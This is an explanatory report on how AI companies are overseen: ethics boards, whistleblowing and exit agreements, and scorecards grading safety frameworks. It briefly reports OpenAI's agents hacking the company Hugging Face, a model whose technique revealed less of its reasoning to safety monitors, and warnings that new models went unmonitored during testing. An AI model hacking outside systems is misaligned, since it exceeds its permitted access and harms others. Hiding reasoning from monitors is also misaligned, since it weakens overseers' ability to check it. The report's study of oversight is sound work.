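The council's design was partly to blame. Google had picked the members without consulting the staff who later objected, and it had published no rule for replacing a member or settling a dispute about one. Whether it kept James, dismissed her or dissolved the council, it would have angered someone. Google had a reason to invite her, since a council meant to reflect public opinion on technology that conservatives also use should probably include some conservatives. But the members had no stated powers and could only lend the company their reputations, so people had nothing else to argue about.

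The council's failure may have made Google more cautious, but it did not start the practice of withholding members' names and does not seem to have spread it across the industry. Google DeepMind withholds most members' names today, but DeepMind was already doing so in 2014, five years before the petition. Other companies, including Meta and OpenAI, went on naming outside advisers after 2019.

### Axon and Microsoft

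Axon's ethics board lasted long enough to influence the company. Barry Friedman, who founded the Policing Project at New York University's law school, chaired the board of outside experts in technology, policing and privacy. The board published its advice. In 2019 it recommended against putting face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed.

In the spring of 2022 Axon asked the board about a small pilot of drones carrying Tasers, to be used only where they might prevent a police shooting. The members voted 8–4 against it, according to the statement quoted by AI News. A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to place armed drones in schools and other likely targets and surround them with cameras that streamed live video. Friedman told The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed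 Drones* (2023) that he had "begged Rick" not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required.

Nine members resigned within a week. The vote implies that the board had twelve members, and The Markup also counts twelve, although Schuett and colleagues counted eleven. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the resigning members wrote that they had joined believing they could influence the company, and that for a time they had. They had accepted that their role was only advisory and that Axon sometimes rejected their advice, but they would not accept Axon rushing ahead against their urging.

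MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that Axon halted the plan as the members were leaving. Smith had defended it days earlier as a contribution to public debate about school safety. The resignations probably added to the pressure, but many other people were attacking the idea, so nobody can say which mattered more. Through the resignations, the public learned how the board had voted and which rule Axon had broken. They had less effect on Axon's strategy. The Markup reported that the company had bought a maker of military drones by September 2023.

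Microsoft's Aether committee is harder to judge from outside. Its co-founder Eric Horvitz, then director of Microsoft's research labs, told a conference in April 2018 that "this committee has teeth" and that the company had cut off significant sales over concerns about AI abuse, according to Cosmic Log's *Microsoft is turning down some sales over AI ethics* (2018). He did not name the customers. CIO Dive initially reported that Microsoft had systematically ended sales to customers who violated its human rights commitments, then updated the article to clarify Horvitz's comments and add a company statement.

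The *Aether Committee* page on Eric Horvitz's website states that he founded Aether in 2016 with Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and has chaired it since. It describes the members as experts in technology, ethics, law and policy from across Microsoft who formulate recommendations. The committee could still have influence if executives usually followed its recommendations. But without the number of lost sales, their value or the reasons for them, outsiders could not tell whether Aether had stopped ten contracts or one, or whether some of the deals would have fallen through anyway.

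Brad Smith disclosed a little more in 2019. Reuters reported that he told an audience at Stanford University that Microsoft had refused to supply facial recognition for a Californian law enforcement agency's cars and body cameras. The software, he said, would have led officers to stop women and people from minorities by mistake too often. He still did not name the agency, but researchers had published evidence of the kind of error he described.

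### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, went much further. In 2019 it published a charter for an Oversight Board that would hear appeals of the company's decisions to remove content from its platforms or leave it up. It put $130 million into a trust to pay for the Board, and the trust deed is public. The trustees may dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member voted on a case. The Board announced its first twenty members in May 2020. They included Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark, and Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of The Guardian.

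A panel of five members considers each case, and a majority of the whole Board must approve the draft decision. Meta must then carry out the ruling on that post unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies, which Meta may reject but must respond to publicly. The Board publishes its decisions with reasons, including any minority view. In its first rulings, in January 2021, it overturned Meta in four of five cases.

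The decision on Donald Trump's accounts that May shows how much a published ruling can reveal. The Board upheld his suspension after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension, and gave the company six months to settle on a proper penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension. The Board also disclosed what it could not find out, which few companies' overseers have done. It reported that Facebook had refused to answer seven of its 46 questions, including some about how the company's design choices might have amplified Trump's posts.

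Some of the answers Facebook did give were poor. In the same case, it told the Board that cross-check, a system of extra review for prominent accounts, affected only a small number of decisions. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal, using documents leaked by a former employee, reported that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The Board then said publicly that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming". The Board had a charter, a trust fund and well-known members, but it depended on the company for its facts and learned more about cross-check from the leak than from its own questions.

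The Board's powers also cover only individual posts. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech. In April the Board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and for publishing nothing about whether it had first checked their effects on human rights, but it could not reverse them. It also does not decide whether Meta may release an AI model, so it is more useful as an example of disclosure than as a check on AI development.

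### Panels named in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (October 2025) announced a council of psychologists, psychiatrists and technology researchers to advise on healthy use of ChatGPT, especially by teenagers. OpenAI wrote that it remained responsible for its own decisions and would share what came out of the work. EMARKETER's *Well-being meets Wild West* counted eight members at the launch. By June 2026, OpenAI's announcement listed six and did not mention anyone leaving.

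The month the council began, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would let adults use ChatGPT for erotica. When OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that it could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age checks. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The public learned this from The Wall Street Journal, not from OpenAI or the council. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises the Journal's account. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the feature would produce erotic text but no explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

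In March OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the retreat to staff and investors as well as advisers, so even if the council was right, its advice may not have been decisive. If the advice had stayed private and the launch had gone ahead, parents might reasonably have assumed that the distinguished experts listed as advisers approved.

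Nine mathematicians avoided that position in September 2026. After a public dispute over how OpenAI was releasing mathematical results produced by its models, the company approached some of them about an external advisory board. They agreed with OpenAI to set up an independent body instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which offers advice to any AI company. Its members, who include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, take no payment and promise to publish their recommendations on their own website. One member, Hairer (2026), wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they had signed nothing limiting their public statements beyond ordinary confidentiality. He expected that the companies might ignore the advice or spin it for publicity.

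OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* presented the group as a guide to reviewing and communicating results. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts. It said the group's recommendations had informed the release, which included procedures for revising and citing the papers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, pointed out that the group's first statement opened by advising companies not to test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models, as The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI seems to have followed the advice on how to publish but not the advice on whether to do the work. The critics could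 point this out within two days because the advice was public.

Later that month, OpenAI gave another outside group more control when it announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is well defined. It let a committee of five physicists decide what to do with the 1,147-page text, and they wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes mathematicians' frustration at the secrecy. The committee accepted the proof in November and said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it was built on. The committee's control reduced disclosure for those few weeks, though it may have led to a more careful check.

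### Ethics washing and the design of a board

These cases bear on the charge of ethics washing, which several scholars made as companies were founding their first panels. Ben Wagner argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that firms and governments were turning to ethics as a softer substitute for law. To tell serious efforts from empty ones, he suggested checking whether outsiders take part early and regularly, whether someone independent has oversight, and whether the organisation explains how it reached its decisions and what happens when its ethics conflict with legal duties. DeepMind Health's panel does fairly well on these tests, while Google's council included outsiders but met few of the other tests.

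The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wrote *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019) days after Google cancelled its council. As a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, he had helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons. Other members had the phrase removed, and the final guidelines listed only critical concerns. Metzinger concluded that industry promotes ethical debate to delay regulation, though he still thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere.

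In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Elettra Bietti accepts that companies use ethics in this way, but warns critics against equating ethics with corporate boards and principles. She argues that critics who do so end up dismissing moral philosophy itself, and lose a way to explain what is wrong with those boards. Axon's departing members illustrate her point, since they gave moral reasons for opposing a plan that the law might well have allowed. Huppert takes a similar position. He wants stronger legislation, and sees ethics panels as a way to push companies beyond the legal minimum.

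The table compares the panels on the points that matter for this argument.

| Panel | Members | Powers | Published output | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's reviewers (2016) | Nine named outsiders | Advice; free choice of subjects | Two annual reports and the expert studies behind them | Closed when the unit moved to Google |
| Google's council (2019) | Eight named outsiders | None stated | None | Cancelled after nine days |
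| Axon's board | Named outsiders, twelve by 2022 | Advice; a right to be consulted | Reports and a resignation statement | Nine members resigned |
| Microsoft's Aether (2016) | Employees; the chair is public | Recommendations | Executives' remarks about refused sales | Works with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI |
| Meta's Oversight Board (2020) | Twenty named outsiders at first | Binding on posts, advisory on policy | Decisions with reasons | Meta changed its policies without it in 2025 |
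| OpenAI's well-being council (2025) | Eight named outsiders, later six | Advice | None from the January briefing, which leaked | "Adult mode" shelved after wider pushback |
| AGMAI (2026) | Nine named outsiders | Advice to any AI company | Recommendations on its own website | OpenAI followed some of its advice |

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process, and resources. Public arguments have mostly been about members, because that is the information companies publish. Legal structure had more effect on which panels survived. DeepMind Health's panel belonged to a unit that its owner could dissolve, whereas Meta could not shut its Oversight Board simply by cutting the next year's budget, because the money was already in a trust.

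Schuett and colleagues discuss whether a board's decisions should bind the company. Few companies are likely to grant that power over a major product launch, but an advisory panel can gain a good deal from two less demanding rules, one letting it publish its advice and another requiring the company to respond publicly by a fixed date. DeepMind's reviewers could publish their advice, and the company responded voluntarily. Meta's Board has both rules. AGMAI has only the right to publish, so OpenAI could describe its October release as informed by the group's recommendations without explaining why it had gone against the first one on the list.

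## Disclosure by current and former staff

Meta's Oversight Board learned the true size of the company's cross-check program from documents that a former employee had leaked to a newspaper. Staff know which committee reviewed a product, how much time it had and who overruled it, and outsiders often have no other way to find out. But employees risk more by talking than reporters and academics do by questioning them.

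### What keeps staff quiet

People who work at AI companies sign confidentiality agreements that protect trade secrets, often cover internal business in general, and still apply after they leave. Non-disparagement agreements go further by forbidding criticism, even when it is accurate and reveals nothing secret. Equity can make these agreements much more powerful. AI companies pay researchers partly in shares or similar units that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. If a company can cancel units that have already vested, it has financial leverage over former employees.

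Current staff can lose their jobs. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* explained in December 2025 that most OpenAI employees work "at will", so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and they may then miss out on large future payouts. Its author, who had covered Edward Snowden's disclosures for The Guardian, found that almost all whistleblowers had tried an official internal channel before approaching a journalist.

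Internal reporting channels carry their own risks. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in Berlin, supports AI company insiders who want to raise concerns. Its *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 75% of successful cases in 2021, the whistleblower had first reported the problem internally, as had 95% of the people in the retaliation cases the SEC documented. The two figures count different groups, so they don't prove that reporting internally is more dangerous, but it offers little protection. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call to the industry, quotes an insider who felt uncomfortable even asking about the company's whistleblowing procedures.

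Whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that California's labour code, for example, forbids retaliation against employees who report a violation of any law or regulation to a government agency or within the company. But many decisions that worry safety researchers are legal. If the chief executive of Tarn, the invented company, overruled its Safety Council without informing the board, he would break Tarn's charter but perhaps no law, so an engineer who reported it might have no protection. California and other states have since passed laws that cover some warnings about catastrophic risk.

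### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its team working on the safety of future, more powerful systems, both left. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published on the news site Vox on 17 May, Piper (2024) explained why former staff said so little about such departures. She had seen the agreement OpenAI asked departing staff to sign, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

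The ban on acknowledging the agreement helped keep it secret, since nobody who had signed could warn colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, had refused to sign. According to AIWI, he risked about $2 million in equity, 85% of his family's net worth at the time, and first wrote about his decision on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers.

Altman replied the day after Piper's article. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, even from people who declined to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had included a provision about cancelling equity, said he had not known about it, and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI.

 

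Piper then published a second article, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes alongside Altman's reply. Her new evidence included documents signed by Altman that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. He may not have read them closely, but they made his statement that he had not known harder to accept.

On 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also released most of them from the ban on criticism. The exceptions were people with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Outsiders could not check how many people were still bound, because anyone still under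 an agreement might have been unable to say so.

One competitor, Anthropic, followed that July by publicly giving up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), part of the non-profit's twice-yearly safety index. Meta did not follow. After its former director of public policy, Sarah Wynn-Williams, published the memoir *Careless People*, the company enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting the book. At a public event in London in late 2025, she stayed silent whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

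In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's confidentiality agreements broke federal rules protecting whistleblowers. The agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before taking concerns to a regulator. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to prevent such reports. The SEC has not disclosed whether it acted on the complaint.

### The "right to warn" letter

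On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter asking AI companies for a right to warn the public about risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counted eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, while The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* described all thirteen as former OpenAI employees. Kokotajlo helped organise the letter. Six people signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

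They asked companies to accept four principles:

- A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
- It would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a qualified independent organisation.
- It would support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
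- It would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first principle. The last principle is the hardest for any company to accept, because the employee would judge whether the other channels had failed, and the information would already be public by the time anyone disputed that judgment.

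Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, thought readers hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. He found one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in The New York Times' report on the letter. Kokotajlo said some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Newton also complained that people who sign such letters rarely connect their worries to particular products or decisions.

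The signatories argued in the letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more. This is a reasonable defence, even though OpenAI had changed its exit terms twelve days earlier. The company had released most former staff from the ban on criticism, but not from their duty of confidentiality. They could call OpenAI reckless, as Kokotajlo did, but could not safely publish the memo or committee minutes that would have supported the charge.

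Kokotajlo went a little further that August, telling Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research on the risks of AGI the company considered appropriate to publish. His claim concerned who made these decisions, but readers had no documents to check it against. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

OpenAI responded to the letter by defending its safety record and agreeing that rigorous debate was crucial. It created a hotline for anonymous concerns, but staff using it would still be reporting to the company, while the signatories had also asked for a route to regulators and independent experts.

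### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

A company's whistleblowing policy sets out which concerns staff may report, who receives them and what protection staff get. In October 2024 OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish one. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) covered concerns including fraud, security, harassment and retaliation. Under AI safety, it listed violations of laws, regulation or company policy, so it did not clearly cover an employee who thought a launch was dangerous but could not point to a broken rule. Reports also went through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute.

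AIWI began a campaign on 30 July 2025 to get other companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 35 signatories supported it, including academics and former AI company employees. According to the press release, published by WIN (2025), an international network of whistleblowing organisations, OpenAI was still the only frontier company with a public policy. AIWI argued that these policies contain procedures and legal guarantees, not trade secrets, and that companies in other industries routinely publish them. In a study of 70 Dutch companies, slightly more than half even published statistics on their cases.

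One AI company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately. Meanwhile, The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets.

In the winter 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute still found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had told the institute it planned to share more, and it published a policy that December. The policy covers breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and leaves other misconduct to internal policies that remain private. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan,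 or to Anthropic's president if they concern him. Anthropic also promised to monitor how well the system works, which no other frontier company had done.

AIWI praised Anthropic for publishing without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. This slightly understates the regulatory pressure, since California had passed a law in September requiring large AI developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel.

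OpenAI replaced its policy in January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says staff should report anything that might break a law or company policy, or that could create a serious health or safety risk to customers, society or OpenAI, so they no longer need to identify a broken rule. The compliance team now handles reports, and the policy links to the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. AIWI quotes The Information's count that the new version met eight of the campaign's 13 recommendations in whole or in part. OpenAI told AIWI that it had started the revision before it saw the group's assessment, so the campaign may have influenced the text without prompting the revision.

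The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that only Anthropic and OpenAI, of nine companies, had published their whistleblowing policies. It also rated the quality of each company's policy out of 10 on 29 criteria, using public documents and survey answers from the companies. The table shows the ratings of five companies on three of these criteria.

| Company | Policy public? | Overall quality | Anonymous two-way contact with investigators | Separate channel for reports about senior executives | Protection for reports to outside AI safety bodies |
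|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Google | No, only its code of conduct | 5.6 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Meta | No, only its harassment policy | 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Google scored almost as well as Anthropic without publishing its policy, because it described the terms in the survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, singled out this openness as an improvement when he spoke to Fortune (2025). But Google employees need the policy itself to rely on those terms, and outsiders cannot check Google's answers against it. None of the nine companies publishes figures on how many reports it receives, what it does about them, or how many of those who made them still work there.

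### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's zero for protecting reports to outside safety bodies looked more serious a few months later. On 1 October 2026 the company confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information in work that included an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. All three had been outspoken. On 11 September Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

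*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, traced the dismissals to a leak inquiry. On 1 September The Information had reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Safety researchers care about this because they read a model's written reasoning to see what it is doing. Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak.

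Security staff called the three researchers, among others, into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker, and asked to see the researchers' messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

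Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and the researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. They also had reasons to be in touch with Greenblatt. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable. Korbak was the technical contact for an investigation by Redwood and the evaluation group METR into how OpenAI's agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face in July. Greenblatt was helping METR with that investigation.

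In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers said OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them, none in writing. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said it was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had needed access for an earlier task, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake.

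OpenAI said that the three researchers had violated its policies more than once, and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside group. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox as such. On 9 October, after the researchers had published their open letter, OpenAI's research leaders announced that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but did not say what it was. They said that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to the text in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

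In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi doubted OpenAI's account but acknowledged that a company can have good legal reasons for not publishing its case against former employees. Without seeing that case, however, outsiders cannot tell a serious breach from a pretext. Many former staff also hold OpenAI's history against it. In April 2024 it dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

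Even if OpenAI was right about all three people, the case exposed a gap in its rules. Its January 2026 policy protects employees who report a concern, but Korbak and Balesni were working with outsiders as part of their jobs. They said nobody had clearly written down which topics and messaging apps were allowed. Their letter asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with external safety organisations. The company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but its 9 October statement contained no such rules. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns.

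### Which disclosures changed the rules

OpenAI corrected its exit agreements far faster than it has answered any other complaint from its staff. Piper could quote the clause, so the company could not dispute it. The threat to equity affected nearly everyone who worked there, and OpenAI gave up almost nothing by removing it because, by Altman's account, the company had never used it. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risks, argues that companies often give way to public criticism because they fear that staff will decide they are working for "the bad guys" and leave. That fear is probably strongest when all staff share a grievance. It did less to protect three researchers whose colleagues could not tell what they had done.

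The effect of resignations is harder to judge. When Leike left in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been struggling to get computing power. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board Featuring Sam Altman After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024) listed three directors and six employees as members, so most of the people reviewing OpenAI's safeguards were its employees. The criticism may have hastened the announcement, but OpenAI had also just begun training its next model, which gave it a separate reason to review safety.

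The "right to warn" letter probably did more for legislation than for company rules. California's 2025 law and a bill in the US Senate both address the problem the signatories described. However, AIWI, which supports their cause, says the direct effect of Kokotajlo's case on policy is unknown.

Other disclosures have so far changed only press coverage. David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety systems team, resigned in September 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026). Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a company has become less optimistic.

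According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman on 29 October what the three dismissed researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives had reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar about its security incidents had not mentioned those warnings.

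## Scorecards that grade companies on disclosure

Several groups read what the leading AI companies have published, grade it against the same criteria and print the results side by side. This method doesn't depend on an insider, who may lose a career for revealing how a company makes decisions and who can inform outsiders about only that company. A company that has published nothing about its overseers appears below competitors that have, and readers can see the gap without knowing much about corporate governance.

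Three scorecards cover governance at least in part. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, grades companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute grades companies' wider safety practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led project, counts the facts developers disclose about their models and themselves.

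### How a scorecard works

The graders start by choosing criteria. SaferAI uses 65, which its researchers drew from work by Campos and colleagues on risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The institute uses 37 indicators and the Stanford team uses 100.

Then they collect evidence, and which evidence they use can affect a score as much as the criteria do. SaferAI reads only the frameworks, because it regards them as formal commitments, whereas a research paper may describe something a company did once. The institute also uses research papers, news reports and the answers to a 35-question survey. The Stanford team asks each company to write a report covering all 100 indicators, and searches public documents itself if the company refuses.

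Companies can usually respond to the graders. The institute sends them its survey before grading. Wan and colleagues send each company its draft scores and give it a week for a first response. SaferAI describes no such step in its method. Four researchers score the frameworks and check one another's work.

The Stanford team awards one point or none for each indicator. SaferAI's scores range from 0%, when a framework does not mention the subject, to 100%, when the company's approach is exemplary. The institute gives its evidence to a panel of experts, who award letter grades from A to F and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

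The graders publish their results in varying detail. SaferAI publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them. The institute publishes its evidence, the survey answers and some of the panel's remarks, but it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much any fact counted.

The three scorecards therefore measure different things. Suppose Tarn, the invented company, published a charter under which its Safety Council could only give advice. The Stanford team would probably award a point, since Tarn had disclosed that a body reviews its models. SaferAI would give some credit for the description and little for the Council's powers. The institute's experts might mark Tarn down for the Council's weakness.

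The results are also not fully independent. The institute's own reviewers decide its grades, but they use SaferAI's indicators and evidence when grading safety frameworks. If SaferAI overlooked a document, the institute's reviewers might miss it too.

### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers the twelve that had done so. The ranking leaves out six others that had made the promise but published no framework, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai). Some of the least open companies therefore avoided a low score.

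Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI's researchers admit that their benchmark is aspirational, since it measures a young industry against standards that other industries took decades to develop.

Governance makes up a quarter of the total score. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would have scored 75%. Both that score and its gap from the median were larger for governance than for any other part of the study. SaferAI suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from banks and airlines, whereas nobody has yet worked out how to set a tolerable level of risk for advanced AI. If so, most companies could improve a lot by copying one another. G42 was the only company to describe a formal management committee for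 risk. Only Anthropic described a risk officer in any detail, and only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver clearly gave a board committee oversight of risk. Seven companies mentioned no internal audit.

One criterion directly concerns governance disclosure. It asks whether a framework describes the company's governance bodies and how they interact. The scores were:

- 90% for Microsoft
- 75% for OpenAI, G42, Naver and Amazon
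- 50% for Anthropic and the chipmaker NVIDIA
- 25% for Meta
- 10% for Google DeepMind, xAI, Cohere and the American start-up Magic.

Microsoft did best because it explained how the framework fits into its ordinary corporate governance and promised to review it every six months. OpenAI described its board's Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and makes recommendations to management.

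A company can score well for its description without having strong oversight. Microsoft scored 0% both for having a management risk committee and for having a committee that advises management on risk, and its governance score was 25%. Anthropic scored 50% for its description and had the highest governance score of any company, 49%. It got credit for its Responsible Scaling Officer and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which SaferAI counts as the only clear oversight body outside a board of directors.

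Google DeepMind scored 10% for a different reason. An earlier version of its framework named three bodies: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, replaced the names with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind still describes the first two councils on its website, so readers can learn more than the score implies, but SaferAI doesn't consider websites in its scoring. A company can edit a web page without changing its formal policy, so it made sense for SaferAI to mark down a framework that no longer named the bodies.

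SaferAI's transparency score grades companies on whether they report on their governance structure, report their risks, and share information with governments and other companies. Each criterion counts for a third of the score, according to the appendix.

| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports its risks | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Reports its governance structure | 75% | 50% | 10% |
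| Shares information with governments and other companies | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Average | 53% | 72% | 28% |

OpenAI described its governance bodies better than Anthropic did, but scored much lower on transparency because its framework did not specify what it would tell governments. Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than the company's standard safeguards. For readers who want to know who oversees these companies, the relevant score is in the second row, not the average.

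OpenAI's 75% score for reporting risks also reflects a promise close to the fourth level of disclosure. For major releases, the company promised to publish its reasons for releasing the model. The promise does not cover decisions to hold a model back, although outsiders would learn more from those decisions about whether the Safety Advisory Group has any influence.

Transparency counts for 5% of the governance score, and governance for 25% of the total. The criterion on governance structure, which is part of transparency, is worth about 1.7% of the governance score and 0.4% of the total. If Google DeepMind raised its score on that criterion from 10% to 100%, its overall score of 20% would rise by less than half a percentage point.

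SaferAI scores every governance criterion from published text, so a company gets credit for a committee or an auditor only if it writes about them. A management risk committee accounts for about 6% of the governance score. Google DeepMind scored 0% on that criterion, either because it has no such committee or because its framework does not mention one.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, to grade nine companies in six domains. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

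The governance domain has four indicators. One covers whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit, and the other three concern whistleblowing. The reviewers considered safety committees mainly under the safety frameworks domain, so a company could get a good governance grade without disclosing much about who approves its models.

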